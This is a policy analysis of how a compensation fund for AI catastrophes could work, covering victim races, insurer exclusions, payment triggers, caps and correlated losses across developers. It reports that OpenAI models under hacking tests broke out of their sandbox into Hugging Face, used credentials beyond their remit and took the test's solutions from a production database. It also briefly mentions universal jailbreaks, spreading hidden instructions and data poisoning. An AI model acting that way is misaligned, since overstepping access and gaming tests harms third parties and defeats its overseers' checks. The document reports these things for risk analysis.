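Victims have a reason to hurry if they think the developer will run out of money. Suppose a developer has $5 billion in assets and 200 victims have each lost $100 million. If the company pays claims in full as courts decide them, the first 50 victims recover their full losses and the other 150 get nothing. Sharing the money equally would give each victim $25 million.

The claimants receive $5 billion between them in either case, apart from legal costs. That makes this race less destructive than a bank run, which in Diamond's example turned $168 into $100. The race can still do damage if early lawsuits force a working company to close, because its future profits might have paid some of the later claims. It is also unfair to people whose injuries take time to appear.

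The race can happen only at companies that might not be able to pay. Trout judged that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly survive a sudden $20 billion liability, but was unsure about OpenAI. Trout thought it would plausibly bankrupt Anthropic and smaller startups, although Anthropic might be able to raise more money. These judgments rest on figures from mid-2025, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $2 billion. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have grown enormously since.

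Victims who were sure of receiving $100 million each from a fund after the incident would have no reason to race each other to court. But bankruptcy law already stops most of that race by freezing lawsuits and making similar claimants share, so a fund would do more good by supplying the missing $15 billion than by preventing a race. It would also have to avoid starting a new race among victims, which would happen if it had a fixed amount of money and paid claims in order of arrival.

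### Investors, customers and staff leaving

Most people who finance a startup can't withdraw their money as depositors can. A shareholder who wants to leave has to find a buyer, and the company keeps the cash she paid for her shares. But a company that spends more than it earns needs new money, which makes it vulnerable in much the way a bank is. Trout cites reports that OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024 and that its own projections implied a loss of up to $14 billion in 2026.

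Suppose a developer needs $10 billion to keep going and asks ten investors for $1 billion each. If all of them agree, each stake will be worth $1.3 billion. If three or more refuse, the company closes and the rest lose their money. No investor wants to pay if she expects the others to refuse, even if she thinks the business is sound. Lenders who hold collateral or can demand early repayment have another reason to move first. Trout describes how OpenAI's backers might react to a huge liability by collecting their collateral or selling what shares they could, and how a fire sale could quickly bankrupt the company.

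An incident fund could prevent some of this. If the developer in the example owed victims $8 billion, most of the new investors' $10 billion would go to paying for past harm. If the fund took over that debt, the money would pay for running the business, so they would have more reason to invest. Investors would need to know before the incident that the fund would pay, or they might leave while it was still deciding. But the payment would also rescue the existing owners, who chose the managers and stood to profit from the risks those managers took. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its shareholders got no such help.

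A fund for victims does less to keep staff, because paying victims would give a talented engineer little reason to stay. Courts in California won't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so staff can leave quickly. More than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to quit in November 2023 after the board removed Altman, and he was soon back in charge. The first to leave a troubled company may get the best offers, and each departure gives those who remain another reason to go. They take much of the company's value with them, because startups own mostly algorithms, brands and know-how.

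Customers gain little by being first to leave an AI provider, unless its rivals have limited capacity. They are more likely to leave because they no longer trust the product or because a regulator has taken it offline. A hospital that thinks a model is dangerous should stop using it whatever other hospitals do. Similarly, the Cato Institute argues that the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and most real bank runs did not fit Diamond and Dybvig's model, in which fear destroys a sound institution. A guarantee is best suited to the kind of run they describe. When customers have good reason to leave, compensating earlier victims does not make the product safe.

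An accident at one developer could also drive customers away from all of them. Trout compares this to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The public and regulators turned against the whole US nuclear industry, which damaged its profits and slowed its growth. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. Business customers may similarly struggle to tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one, because they can't easily inspect what goes into a model. Each developer then depends on its competitors' conduct, and a careless one can benefit from the good reputation that others have built.

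Insurance for victims didn't protect the nuclear industry's reputation. Plant operators already had liability cover at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, and a federal law had supported compensation for nuclear accidents since 1957. Nobody can know how bad the reaction would have been without that cover. But people were worried about living near reactors, and compensation after an accident did little to ease that worry.

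The industry responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by its policyholders. A company must belong to the institute to buy the insurance, and its inspection results affect its premium. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation but stresses that federal regulators could still take away a plant's license. An AI fund might likewise increase confidence more by inspecting its members than by paying claims. But a shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer and embarrassing evidence began to emerge, other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle.

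### Insurers withdrawing cover

Insurers have moved fastest. For years, ordinary business policies covered many losses involving AI because nothing in them excluded it, a situation known as "silent AI." In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most US general liability insurers build on, made available three optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes only injury and damage under product liability cover.

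CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions in 2026, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. By April, regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. W. R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim that involved "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a victim could lose the benefit of the insurance just by mentioning AI in a lawsuit.

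Insurers with permission to exclude AI may not do so. AIG has approval but told regulators that it has no current plans to use it. A lawyer whom Jergler interviewed in July expected insurers to adopt the exclusion clauses soon, but said that nobody would know how widely until customers renewed their policies. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) still found that most insurers were silent on AI and that the market had no clear standard. Policies that don't mention AI account for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to it, according to a report cited in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*.

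Each insurer has a reason to exclude AI before the others do. Suppose ten insurers each have ten customers that rely heavily on the same AI model. If nine of the insurers exclude AI and all of those customers move to the tenth, it will have a hundred customers that one faulty update could harm at once. But an insurer that excludes AI while its rivals still cover it may lose good customers. Policies also usually run for a year, so insurers can't all leave in a weekend as depositors can.

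Much of the withdrawal would probably happen even if each insurer ignored its competitors. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line, which could pass thousands of defective products before anyone noticed, where an ordinary mistake might have let one through. Insurers have little history from which to price such losses. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) likewise attributes their reluctance to poor data and the fear of very large claims.

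*Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) predicts that worries about insuring AI liability will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted." Existing policies already cover much of AI liability, and cover written specifically for AI should grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance also began with tiny amounts of cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Some early evidence supports this view. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. In October, the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, argued against broad exclusions and spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" (*Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini, 2026).

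But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS expects companies to adopt AI much faster. The optimists' evidence is also strongest for ordinary claims, such as an injury caused by a faulty product. Abraham and Sharkey themselves recommend judging each type of liability separately. Insurers that learn to cover chatbot errors and defective products may still refuse to cover a failure that hits thousands of companies on the same day. The small number of claims so far is weak evidence about that kind of loss, because a rare disaster produces no claims until it happens.

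Governments have persuaded private insurers to cover terrorism again by taking on the largest losses. After Irish Republican Army bombs in London in 1992 and 1993, reinsurers, which insure other insurers, stopped covering terrorism in Britain. The government helped set up a shared pool, Pool Re, and backed it against the worst losses so that buildings in central London could still be insured. The United States passed a law offering insurers similar backing in 2002, after the September 11 attacks.

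An incident fund could do the same for AI, and in this case it would pay out after the event insurers fear. If the fund covered losses above a fixed level, an insurer would know the most that one faulty model could cost it and would have less reason to exclude AI altogether. The insurer would still have to price losses below that level, which it can't do well without knowing how its customers use AI.

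## Defining what is covered and valuing the harm

A fund that covers the largest AI losses needs a rule for which losses count and a way to value each one. Deposit insurers can do both with little effort because a failed bank's records show every balance to the cent. Someone harmed by an AI system has to show that the system caused the harm, establish who is responsible for it, and prove what the harm was worth before the fund can determine what she is owed.

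### Why AI harm is hard to price

Several companies are usually involved when an AI model harms someone. Suppose a nurse gives a hospital patient the wrong dose on the advice of an AI assistant. One company trained the model, another built the assistant, and the hospital switched off a warning. A court values the harm at $10 million and assigns half the blame to the model's developer. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect all $10 million from the developer, which then has to pursue the others for their shares. Under proportionate liability, she can collect only $5 million from the developer, so a fund paying in its place would owe half as much as under the first rule. A 2025 California law stops a company from arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026), but the developer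 can still blame the hospital.

Some harm can be detected across a population even though nobody can identify the victims. Suppose 1,000 people with a certain illness would have died this year anyway, and a chatbot's bad advice raises the number to 1,100. Statisticians might detect the extra 100 deaths, but no family could show that theirs was one of them. Each death has about a 9% chance of being due to the chatbot, and US civil courts normally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so every family would lose. A fund could instead pay each family 9% of a full award. The total would be about right, but the 100 families the chatbot harmed would get very little. Harm that takes years to appear raises the same problem, because other possible causes accumulate in the meantime.

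The dollar value assigned to a death depends on what the value is used for. The US Department of Transportation values each death prevented at more than $13 million when it decides whether a safety rule is worth its cost. It bases that figure on what people will pay to avoid small risks. The fund that Congress set up after the September 11 attacks paid bereaved families about $2.1 million on average, calculated largely from the victims' lost earnings. For an accident that killed 1,000 people, the first method would give a total of more than $13 billion and the second about $2.1 billion.

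Other losses, such as leaked private messages or a ruined wetland, have no market price. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989, economists surveyed households across the United States and estimated that Americans would pay $2.8 billion to prevent a similar spill. Exxon settled the governments' civil claims for $900 million. A fund could avoid disputes over the value of such losses by paying only for repairs, but then it would not cover damage that nobody can repair.

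A fund can't pay for human extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate. It would also struggle in much less severe catastrophes. If an attack shut down banks and power for months, the fund's payments might not reach anyone, or might buy very little. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) deals only with catastrophes that are still insurable. An incident fund needs a similar upper limit on what it promises to cover, and anything worse has to be prevented by other means.

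### Choosing a trigger

A court finding of liability is the most accurate trigger for payment, because both sides present evidence and the fund pays only what the developer owes. This trigger suits a fund meant to cover judgments that developers can't pay. But litigation is slow, and this trigger doesn't help a victim who can't afford to sue or whose case has no legal precedent.

An official could certify incidents instead. The US government does this for terrorism under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the 2002 law that brought insurers back to covering terrorism after September 11. Insurers pay their customers first, then claim part of the money from the Treasury. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury, the Treasury secretary must certify the attack after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security. The attack must have caused more than $5 million in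 losses, and the Treasury pays only if the year's certified losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer bears a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums on the types of policy the law covers, and the government pays 80% of losses above that, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). An insurer with $1 billion in such premiums and $500 million in claims would bear the first $200 million and $60 million of the rest, and the Treasury would pay $240 million.

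Nobody has seen these layers work. As of September 2025, the Treasury had never certified an attack, not even the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, and the program had paid out nothing (Congressional Research Service, 2025). This doesn't prove that the program has failed, because it was built for much bigger losses and insurers have kept selling terrorism cover. But nobody knows how quickly an official would decide, or how much politics would affect the decision. The nuclear industry is a closer cautionary example. Federal law strips defendants of most defenses after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", but in 1980 the regulator ruled that Three Mile Island was not one. Insurers still paid claims from that accident because payment did not depend on the ruling.

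Congress has been considering a deadline for deciding whether to certify an event as terrorism under the federal terrorism insurance program, which expires at the end of 2027. The House passed a seven-year extension by 373 votes to 15 in June 2026, and the Senate passed its own version in September, according to the Real Estate Roundtable's *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance*. The House version would raise the $5 million floor to $10 million from 2029 and require the Treasury to give public notice within 30 days of starting to consider an event (House Financial Services Committee, 2026). The Treasury would then have 90 days from that notice to make a final decision, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*. An AI fund that relied on certification would need a similar deadline and a rule for what happens if the official misses it.

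A fund for AI catastrophes would need a different test from the one in the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which counts an attack as terrorism only if someone carried it out to coerce the American public or government. An AI agent that damages a power station while pursuing an unrelated task has no such purpose, and proving what a human attacker intended can take years.

In June 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the US government blamed on Russia's military, spread from Ukraine and disabled tens of thousands of computers at the drug company Merck. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance, but its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action". A New Jersey court ruled in 2022 that the exclusion applied only to traditional warfare, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's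 highest court was due to hear the case. The dispute lasted more than six years and was about who had attacked whom and why, since nobody seriously disputed the damage to Merck's computers. An incident fund that excluded acts of war could have the same dispute with victims the first time a foreign government's hackers used a developer's model.

A money threshold avoids questions of motive and keeps small claims out. But someone has to add up the losses before anyone knows whether the fund will pay, and a small difference in the total can greatly change the payout. If the fund covers all losses once they reach $1 billion, it pays victims nothing for an incident that costs $990 million and $1.01 billion for one that costs $1.01 billion. Everyone involved would have a strong reason to dispute that $20 million difference in the estimate. If the fund covers only losses above $1 billion, it pays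 $10 million for the larger incident, which leaves much less to dispute. This works only if the developer or its own insurer actually pays the first $1 billion.

Catastrophe bonds offer a faster method. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets. The party seeking protection pays them a high yearly return, but if a defined disaster happens, they lose some or all of their money, which goes toward the damage. Many of these bonds pay according to a measurement, such as wind speed, so nobody has to assess individual losses first. But the measurement can fail to match the damage. Jamaica's $150 million bond pays according to a hurricane's path and air pressure. It paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl damaged the island in 2024 and paid in full after the much stronger Hurricane Melissa in 2025.

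AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for AI developers. Its example of a measurable event is an AI system gaining access, on its own, to resources above some limit. That could happen without hurting anyone, and the trigger would miss a flawed medical model that killed thousands without acquiring anything. The article also considers paying when AI losses across the whole industry pass a set level. This avoids disputes over which developer was responsible, but it spreads the cost of one company's carelessness across all of them. The article favors combining triggers, so that a technical failure puts the money into escrow and a court confirms liability before anyone receives it. Victims would know the money existed, but they would wait as long as under a court trigger.

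If five developers each paid about $10 million a year and investors wanted a return of 10% to 14%, the bonds would provide only $350 million to $500 million of cover. The 14% figure is based on a guess that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year and would want six times that on top. With so little history, the true figure could be very different.

A no-fault fund would pay whenever an AI system had caused harm, whether or not anyone was to blame. This is closest to what Erdélyi and Erdélyi wanted for victims who have no legal claim. It would avoid the dispute over carelessness, which is often the longest, but victims would still have to show that AI caused the harm. It would also probably cost the most, since more people would qualify.

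### Two definitions of an AI catastrophe

Trout proposes making developers responsible for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that "cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses". The term is modeled on nuclear law. Trout suggests possible criteria, including a sum of money, particular technical failures, the type of threat (a biological weapon, for example) and damage to critical infrastructure, but does not choose among them or set numbers.

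The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a model bill for US states in July 2026, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would apply to any developer that has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a single training run, though states could change that figure. Both proposals impose strict liability.

| | Trout | Future of Life Institute |
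|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | An event that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have | 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or over $1 billion of property damage |
| Who is liable | The developer alone | Every frontier developer that contributed to the model, each for the full amount |
| Companies that deploy the model, and users | Not liable | Exempt from the bill but still liable under other laws |
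| Limit on damages | Yes, well above what the developer could pay | None |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes | No |

The bill counts deaths, injuries and property damage over any twelve months as well as in single events, so harm that accumulates slowly can qualify. The 100 extra deaths in the chatbot example would just reach the threshold, but the bill wouldn't help those families much because each would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the death. Families may also have to wait to learn whether the threshold is met. The family of the tenth person to die can't know whether 90 more deaths will follow, and if the count stops at 99, ordinary negligence law applies. Victims have six years from discovering an injury to sue, so they have time to find out.

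The property test could miss expensive incidents, such as a cyberattack that halts thousands of businesses for a week and costs them billions in lost sales without damaging property in the legal sense. Such an attack would qualify more easily under the critical infrastructure test, which has no minimum sum but depends on what a court considers "significant".

Trout's definition covers near misses, which the bill leaves out. If an incident injured a few people but almost killed thousands, the injured could therefore benefit from strict liability. But someone has to judge what "easily could have" happened, so an official would probably have to apply the definition, with the delays that certification brings.

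### What the Hugging Face break-in would have paid

From July 9 to July 13, 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible. On July 21, OpenAI said the models were its own. The dates come from *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

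The losses known from the two companies' accounts were fairly small:

- The models had access to a limited set of internal datasets and several of the credentials that Hugging Face's services use, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).
- They took solutions to the test from Hugging Face's production database, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged, and used four accounts on four other companies' services.
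- Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire outside investigators. It also advised its users to replace their own access credentials as a precaution.

Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its platform. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that such findings are limited, because finding no large transfer in the logs investigators reviewed doesn't prove that no data was taken. Any assessor for a fund would face the same uncertainty about whether data was stolen.

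Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted OpenAI to publish the full record of what its models had done and to commit $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's community could build cyber defenses. OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). The $100 million was not an estimate of loss, so a fund that paid for losses would have had no basis for paying it, and no fund could have supplied the records.

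The company's market value doesn't show the loss either. Within weeks, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $13 billion, nearly twice the $7 billion valuation in an investment offer Hugging Face had turned down the year before (Fortune, 2026). The break-in might still have lowered the price, but nobody can observe what Nvidia would have paid without it.

To compare the triggers, suppose the cleanup cost Hugging Face $3 million. This figure and the $5 million fixed payment in the table are both invented.

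| Trigger | Payment to Hugging Face by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A court finds OpenAI liable | Nothing |
| An official certifies an incident as defined in California's AI reporting law | Nothing |
| Property damage exceeds $1 billion | Nothing |
| An AI agent breaks into another company's systems | $5 million, soon after July 21 |
| No fault | $3 million, once Hugging Face had documented its costs |

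The court trigger would have paid nothing because no reported lawsuit seeks damages for Hugging Face. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in September over the break-in, seeking an order against further hacking. It alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". California's attorney general sued in November, seeking changed practices and financial penalties (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*).

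California's reporting law shows how a reasonable-sounding definition can miss an incident. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that large developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents only if they kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law leaves out the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Under a $5 million floor like the one in the terrorism act, coverage would have depended on whether users' time counted as a loss. If 200,000 users each spent 15 minutes replacing credentials, and their time was worth $60 an hour, they lost another $3 million. The total passes the floor if that amount is included but falls $2 million short if it isn't.

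The break-in might count as one of Trout's near misses. Many companies use models from Hugging Face, so tampering with those models could have caused widespread harm. OpenAI could reply that its own models were only looking for test answers. Even if an official sided with Hugging Face, OpenAI would be strictly liable only for the harm that occurred.

A fund using the measurable-event trigger would have paid quickly, but only because OpenAI admitted responsibility. A fund that covered only its members' models could not have known until July 21 whether the incident was covered, while one that covered AI agents of any origin could have started work on July 16. A loose definition would also be expensive. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that California's attorney general called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents" at OpenAI. If half of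 them met the definition, fixed payments of $5 million each would total $200 million. That is a large part of what the proposed catastrophe bonds could cover, and much of it might go to people who had lost almost nothing.

### Caps and fixed schedules

A fund can make its promise more like a deposit by fixing payouts in advance. The US program for people injured by vaccines does this in part. It lists injuries and how soon after vaccination each must appear, and it presumes that the vaccine caused any injury that fits. It pays $250,000 for a death and at most $250,000 for pain and suffering, while payments for medical costs and lost earnings depend on the case. An AI fund could publish a similar schedule, with a set amount for each death and for each day a hospital can't use its computers. Victims could look up roughly what they were owed, and the fund could pay in weeks.

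But a schedule ignores differences between people. If it pays $1 million for every death, the family of a surgeon who would have won $6 million in court gets $5 million less, while a family that could have proved only $300,000 gets $700,000 more. Schedules also go out of date. Congress set the vaccine program's figures in 1986 and still hadn't raised them by 2024, though prices had nearly tripled. AI systems change faster than vaccines do, so a list written today would leave out injuries nobody has thought of yet.

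A cap on the total paid for each incident protects the fund but leaves victims less certain of what they will receive. If the cap is $10 billion and each victim loses $10 million, 1,000 victims would recover in full, but 2,000 would each recover half, and nobody would know the number until the claims were in. With fixed payments per person, victims know what they will receive, but the fund doesn't know the total it will owe. Deposit insurers can estimate both amounts because banks report their insured deposits before a failure. Nobody can list the future victims of an AI incident, so a fund that promises fixed amounts needs a backer to cover the extra claims if there are unexpectedly many victims.

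Trout argues that capping a developer's liability costs victims less than it appears to, because they can't collect more than the company can pay anyway. Suppose an incident causes $30 billion of harm and the developer has $5 billion. With unlimited liability and no insurance, as under the Future of Life Institute's bill, victims share $5 billion. If liability is capped at $20 billion and fully insured, they share $20 billion. The argument is weaker for a company like Google, which could pay far more than a startup. If its liability were capped at $20 billion, victims of the same incident would lose $10 billion they might otherwise have collected. Trout also thinks a cap much above $200 billion would hardly make developers more careful and would mainly lead them to scale back their activity.

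As a compromise, the fund could pay the scheduled amount quickly, and victims could keep the right to sue the developer for the rest. The surgeon's family would have $1 million within weeks and could still sue for the other $5 million. But the developer would again face claims of unknown size, and families with large losses would again have a reason to rush to collect before the others.

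## Sizing the fund when incidents are not independent

The average yearly loss a fund covers is a starting point for deciding how much money it should hold. If the fund has a handful of large members, the amount depends mostly on how often several of them will have a loss in the same year, and nobody has good figures on that for AI developers.

### What pooling can do

Pooling steadies losses because some members' good years offset other members' bad ones. To see how much, take a pool of n equal members. Each member's yearly loss has a variance of s², which measures how widely the loss spreads around its average. The square root, s, is the standard deviation. Any two members' losses have a correlation of r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the pool's total loss is ns² from the members individually, plus 2rs² for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs.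 Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss per member:

s²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)r]

The table compares a hypothetical group of six developers with the 4,205 US banks and savings institutions that the FDIC insures. It gives the standard deviation of the average loss, so a smaller number means the pool's average loss varies less.

| Pool | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Six developers | 0.41s | 0.76s |
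| 4,205 banks | 0.015s | 0.71s |

If losses are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the developers' average loss is about 26 times that of the banks'. At a correlation of 0.5, the banks' standard deviation is only about 7% lower than the developers'. The variance of a pool's average loss is rs² + (1 − r)s²/n, where n is the number of members, r is the correlation between their losses, and s is the standard deviation of each member's loss. Adding members shrinks only the second term, so the variance can never fall below rs². At a correlation of 0.5, a pool of any size is therefore no steadier than two independent members, and doubling the six developers to twelve would lower the standard deviation only from 0.76s to 0.74s.

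Real developers also differ in size, which makes the pool less effective at spreading risk. If one of the six carried half the risk and the other five carried a tenth each, the pool would spread risk only as well as 3.3 equal members would, even with no correlation between incidents.

### An illustration with a shared cause

In a hypothetical example, each of six developers has a 2% chance a year of an incident that costs the fund $30 billion. The fund's expected cost is 6 × 2% × $30 billion, or $3.6 billion a year. This figure is the same even if the risks are linked, because the expected total is always the sum of the expected costs for each developer.

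Now suppose 30% of each developer's risk comes from a single cause that would hit all six at once, such as a flaw in software they all use. The shared cause then has a 0.6% chance of striking each year, and the rest of each developer's risk stays independent.

| Developers with a loss | Cost to the fund | Chance in a year if independent | Chance in a year with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
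| None | $0 | 88.6% | 91.3% |
| One | $30 billion | 10.8% | 7.8% |
| Two | $60 billion | 0.55% | 0.28% |
| Three to five | $90–150 billion | 0.015% | 0.005% |
| All six | $180 billion | practically zero | 0.6% |

With the shared cause, the fund would face costs of $180 billion in a single year about once in 167 years, compared with about once in 16 billion years if the developers were independent. The shared cause raises the standard deviation of the fund's yearly cost only from about $10 billion to $16 billion, so the standard deviation barely reflects how much more likely such a year becomes.

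Insurers often plan for the worst year in 100 or in 250. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends estimates at those levels for AI catastrophes too. In the example, a fund that plans for the worst year in 100 needs $30 billion with or without the shared cause, so that standard misses the shared cause's effect. A fund that plans for the worst year in 250 needs $60 billion if the developers are independent and $180 billion with the shared cause. The increase appears once the shared cause accounts for about a fifth of each developer's risk. Nobody knows whether the share is 10% or 30%, so an estimate of the reserve could be off by a factor of three.

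It would take a long time to learn from claims whether the developers' risks are linked. The fund has a 30% chance of going ten years without a claim if the developers are independent, and a 40% chance if there is a shared cause. Ten years without a claim would therefore be slight evidence that the risks are linked, although members would probably see it as a reason to pay less.

The fund could also run short in its early years. Contributions of $3.6 billion a year would only cover the average payout, leaving nothing for a reserve. To build a $180 billion reserve over ten years, the fund would need another $3 billion a year from each developer, and there is a 6% chance that the shared cause would occur before the reserve was full.

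Even a good estimate of the correlation between developers would not be enough to size the fund. In the example, the correlation between any two developers is about 0.3. Suppose that shared causes instead hit three of the six developers at random, about once in 32 years. The yearly risk for each developer could still be 2% and the correlation between any two about 0.3, but a reserve of $90 billion would cover nearly every year. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) makes the general point for groups of AI models that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often the whole group will fail together. Whoever sizes the fund has to identify the events that could hit every member and estimate the chance of each.

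### Why AI losses would be linked

The best-known reason AI incidents may not be independent is that many businesses rely on the same model. Trout and colleagues estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold about 80% of the market. If a fault in one model cost a thousand companies $30 million each, an insurer that covered them all would get a thousand claims at once. CSIS compares this exposure to terrorism or a pandemic and thinks the usual ways of spreading risk through reinsurance would not work for it.

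If the fund's members are developers, though, the same fault causes a single $30 billion loss at one member. Heavy reliance on a single model increases its developer's losses. Losses are correlated across members because of what the developers share.

AI developers share suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on, according to Trout and colleagues, and many agents connect to other software through the same standard, the Model Context Protocol. A flaw in that standard could expose several developers' models on the same day. A cloud outage is the most obvious shared failure but perhaps not the most expensive for this fund, because it mainly stops models from working. The fund's definition of a covered loss would determine whether customers could claim for lost business.

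Developers also train their models on similar data with similar methods, so an attack that works on one model may work on others. Researchers have demonstrated "universal jailbreaks," which get past the safeguards of many models, and hidden instructions that spread from one AI agent to another. Someone who poisoned a widely used source of training data could affect every developer that relied on it. Trout and colleagues add that agents from different companies may trigger harmful reactions in each other, as trading programs have done in sudden stock market crashes.

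Copied weights can also link incidents. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model or build on it. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a US developer's open model. The chatbot may inherit the original model's flaws, and a later correction by the US developer won't fix copies that other companies have already downloaded. If several members of the fund had built on another developer's weights, one mistake by that developer could cause losses for all of them.

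Losses can be linked even when the incidents are unrelated. A single appeal court ruling that broadened liability could raise the cost of every pending claim against every developer. Trout and colleagues partly blame such unexpected legal changes for the near-collapse of some US liability insurance markets in the 1980s.

Failures may be less correlated than this list suggests. Each developer runs several kinds of model, which fail in different ways. Most companies that build AI applications keep a second provider's model ready as a backup, and developers replace their systems so often that a shared flaw may not last long. Trout and colleagues found no universal attack that had caused a major loss. But a backup is most useful when a model visibly stops working. If the model keeps working but gives harmful answers, its users may not know to switch.

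### What tests of AI models have measured

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. It also uses 20 models' ratings of how well the résumé fit the job description in 1,800 pairings. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time.

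Models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An incident fund therefore couldn't rely on company names to work out which members' risks were linked, and would need the right to ask members what they had built their models from.

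The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so it is not the r in the pooling formula. Some of the agreement may also come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) comes closer to measuring r. Nine models from seven companies judged how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair.

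Kohli calculates that the nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones, using the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)r). This is the reciprocal of the pooling formula, and it also levels off as n grows. At a correlation of 0.39, no number of models could be equivalent to more than 2.6 independent ones. Human annotators on the same task were equivalent to 5.8 independent ones, so the difficulty of the questions probably explains only part of the models' correlation.

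Chen directly measured how often all the models fail on the same question. All 67 models, from 21 providers, got the same 17 of 330 math problems wrong, or 5.2%. The rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models was 2.3%. The gap grew with the number of models, so it should be smaller for six developers. The results also depended on the type of test. At least one model got each multiple-choice science question right, but when the models had to answer 79 of those questions without the options, they all failed on the same 10.

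None of these tests measured losses. Two developers would have a catastrophe in the same year only if both their models failed in ways that could cause one and the safeguards around both failed too. Developers whose models make the same mistakes on a math test may differ greatly in their security, monitoring and customers, which would make real losses less correlated than test errors. But a math test doesn't involve an attacker, and an attacker who finds a trick that works on one model will probably try it on the others, which could make losses more correlated.

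The studies are good evidence against setting the correlation at zero, but they don't justify setting it at 0.39. For now, a designer would do better to list several specific shared causes, estimate the cost and probability of each, and see how much the required reserve changes.

### The deposit fund's deficit in 2009

Bank failures aren't independent either. The Congressional Research Service (2014) counted no US bank failures in 2005 or 2006, 3 in 2007, 25 in 2008, 140 in 2009, 157 in 2010 and 92 in 2011. If those 417 failures had been independent and equally likely in any year, nearly every year would have had between 45 and 75.

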